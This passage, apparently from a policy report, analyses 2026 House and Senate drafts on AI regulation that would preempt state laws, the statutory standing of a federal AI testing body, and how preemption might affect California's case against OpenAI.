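*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. A statutory basis would help a testing body that has had three names in three years, because a commerce secretary could no longer change its purpose with a press statement. It would not by itself give the body a right to examine models. House Democrats, unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, and *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) quotes a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

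A Senate draft from September goes further on enforcement. It would override state AI laws, but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No state law discussed here lets a state block a release. On paper, the Senate draft would be a better trade for safety than the House draft. Its value would depend on whether the officials who decide what to block have good tests and enough independence to use them. The government blocked Fable 5 without a published standard or a test by its own institute.

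Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. They compete with dozens of other AI bills in Congress, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). If a new law's ban on state rules began at once but its federal audits took two years to organise, there would be no binding rules on frontier models in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal body had hired its staff and started testing.

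The wording of a ban would also determine what happens to cases like the one against OpenAI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act plainly target the development of AI models, so the House draft would suspend them. California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance apply to every business, and Bonta could argue that a ban on AI rules does not cover them. OpenAI could reply that a court order about how it tests its models would still regulate AI development.
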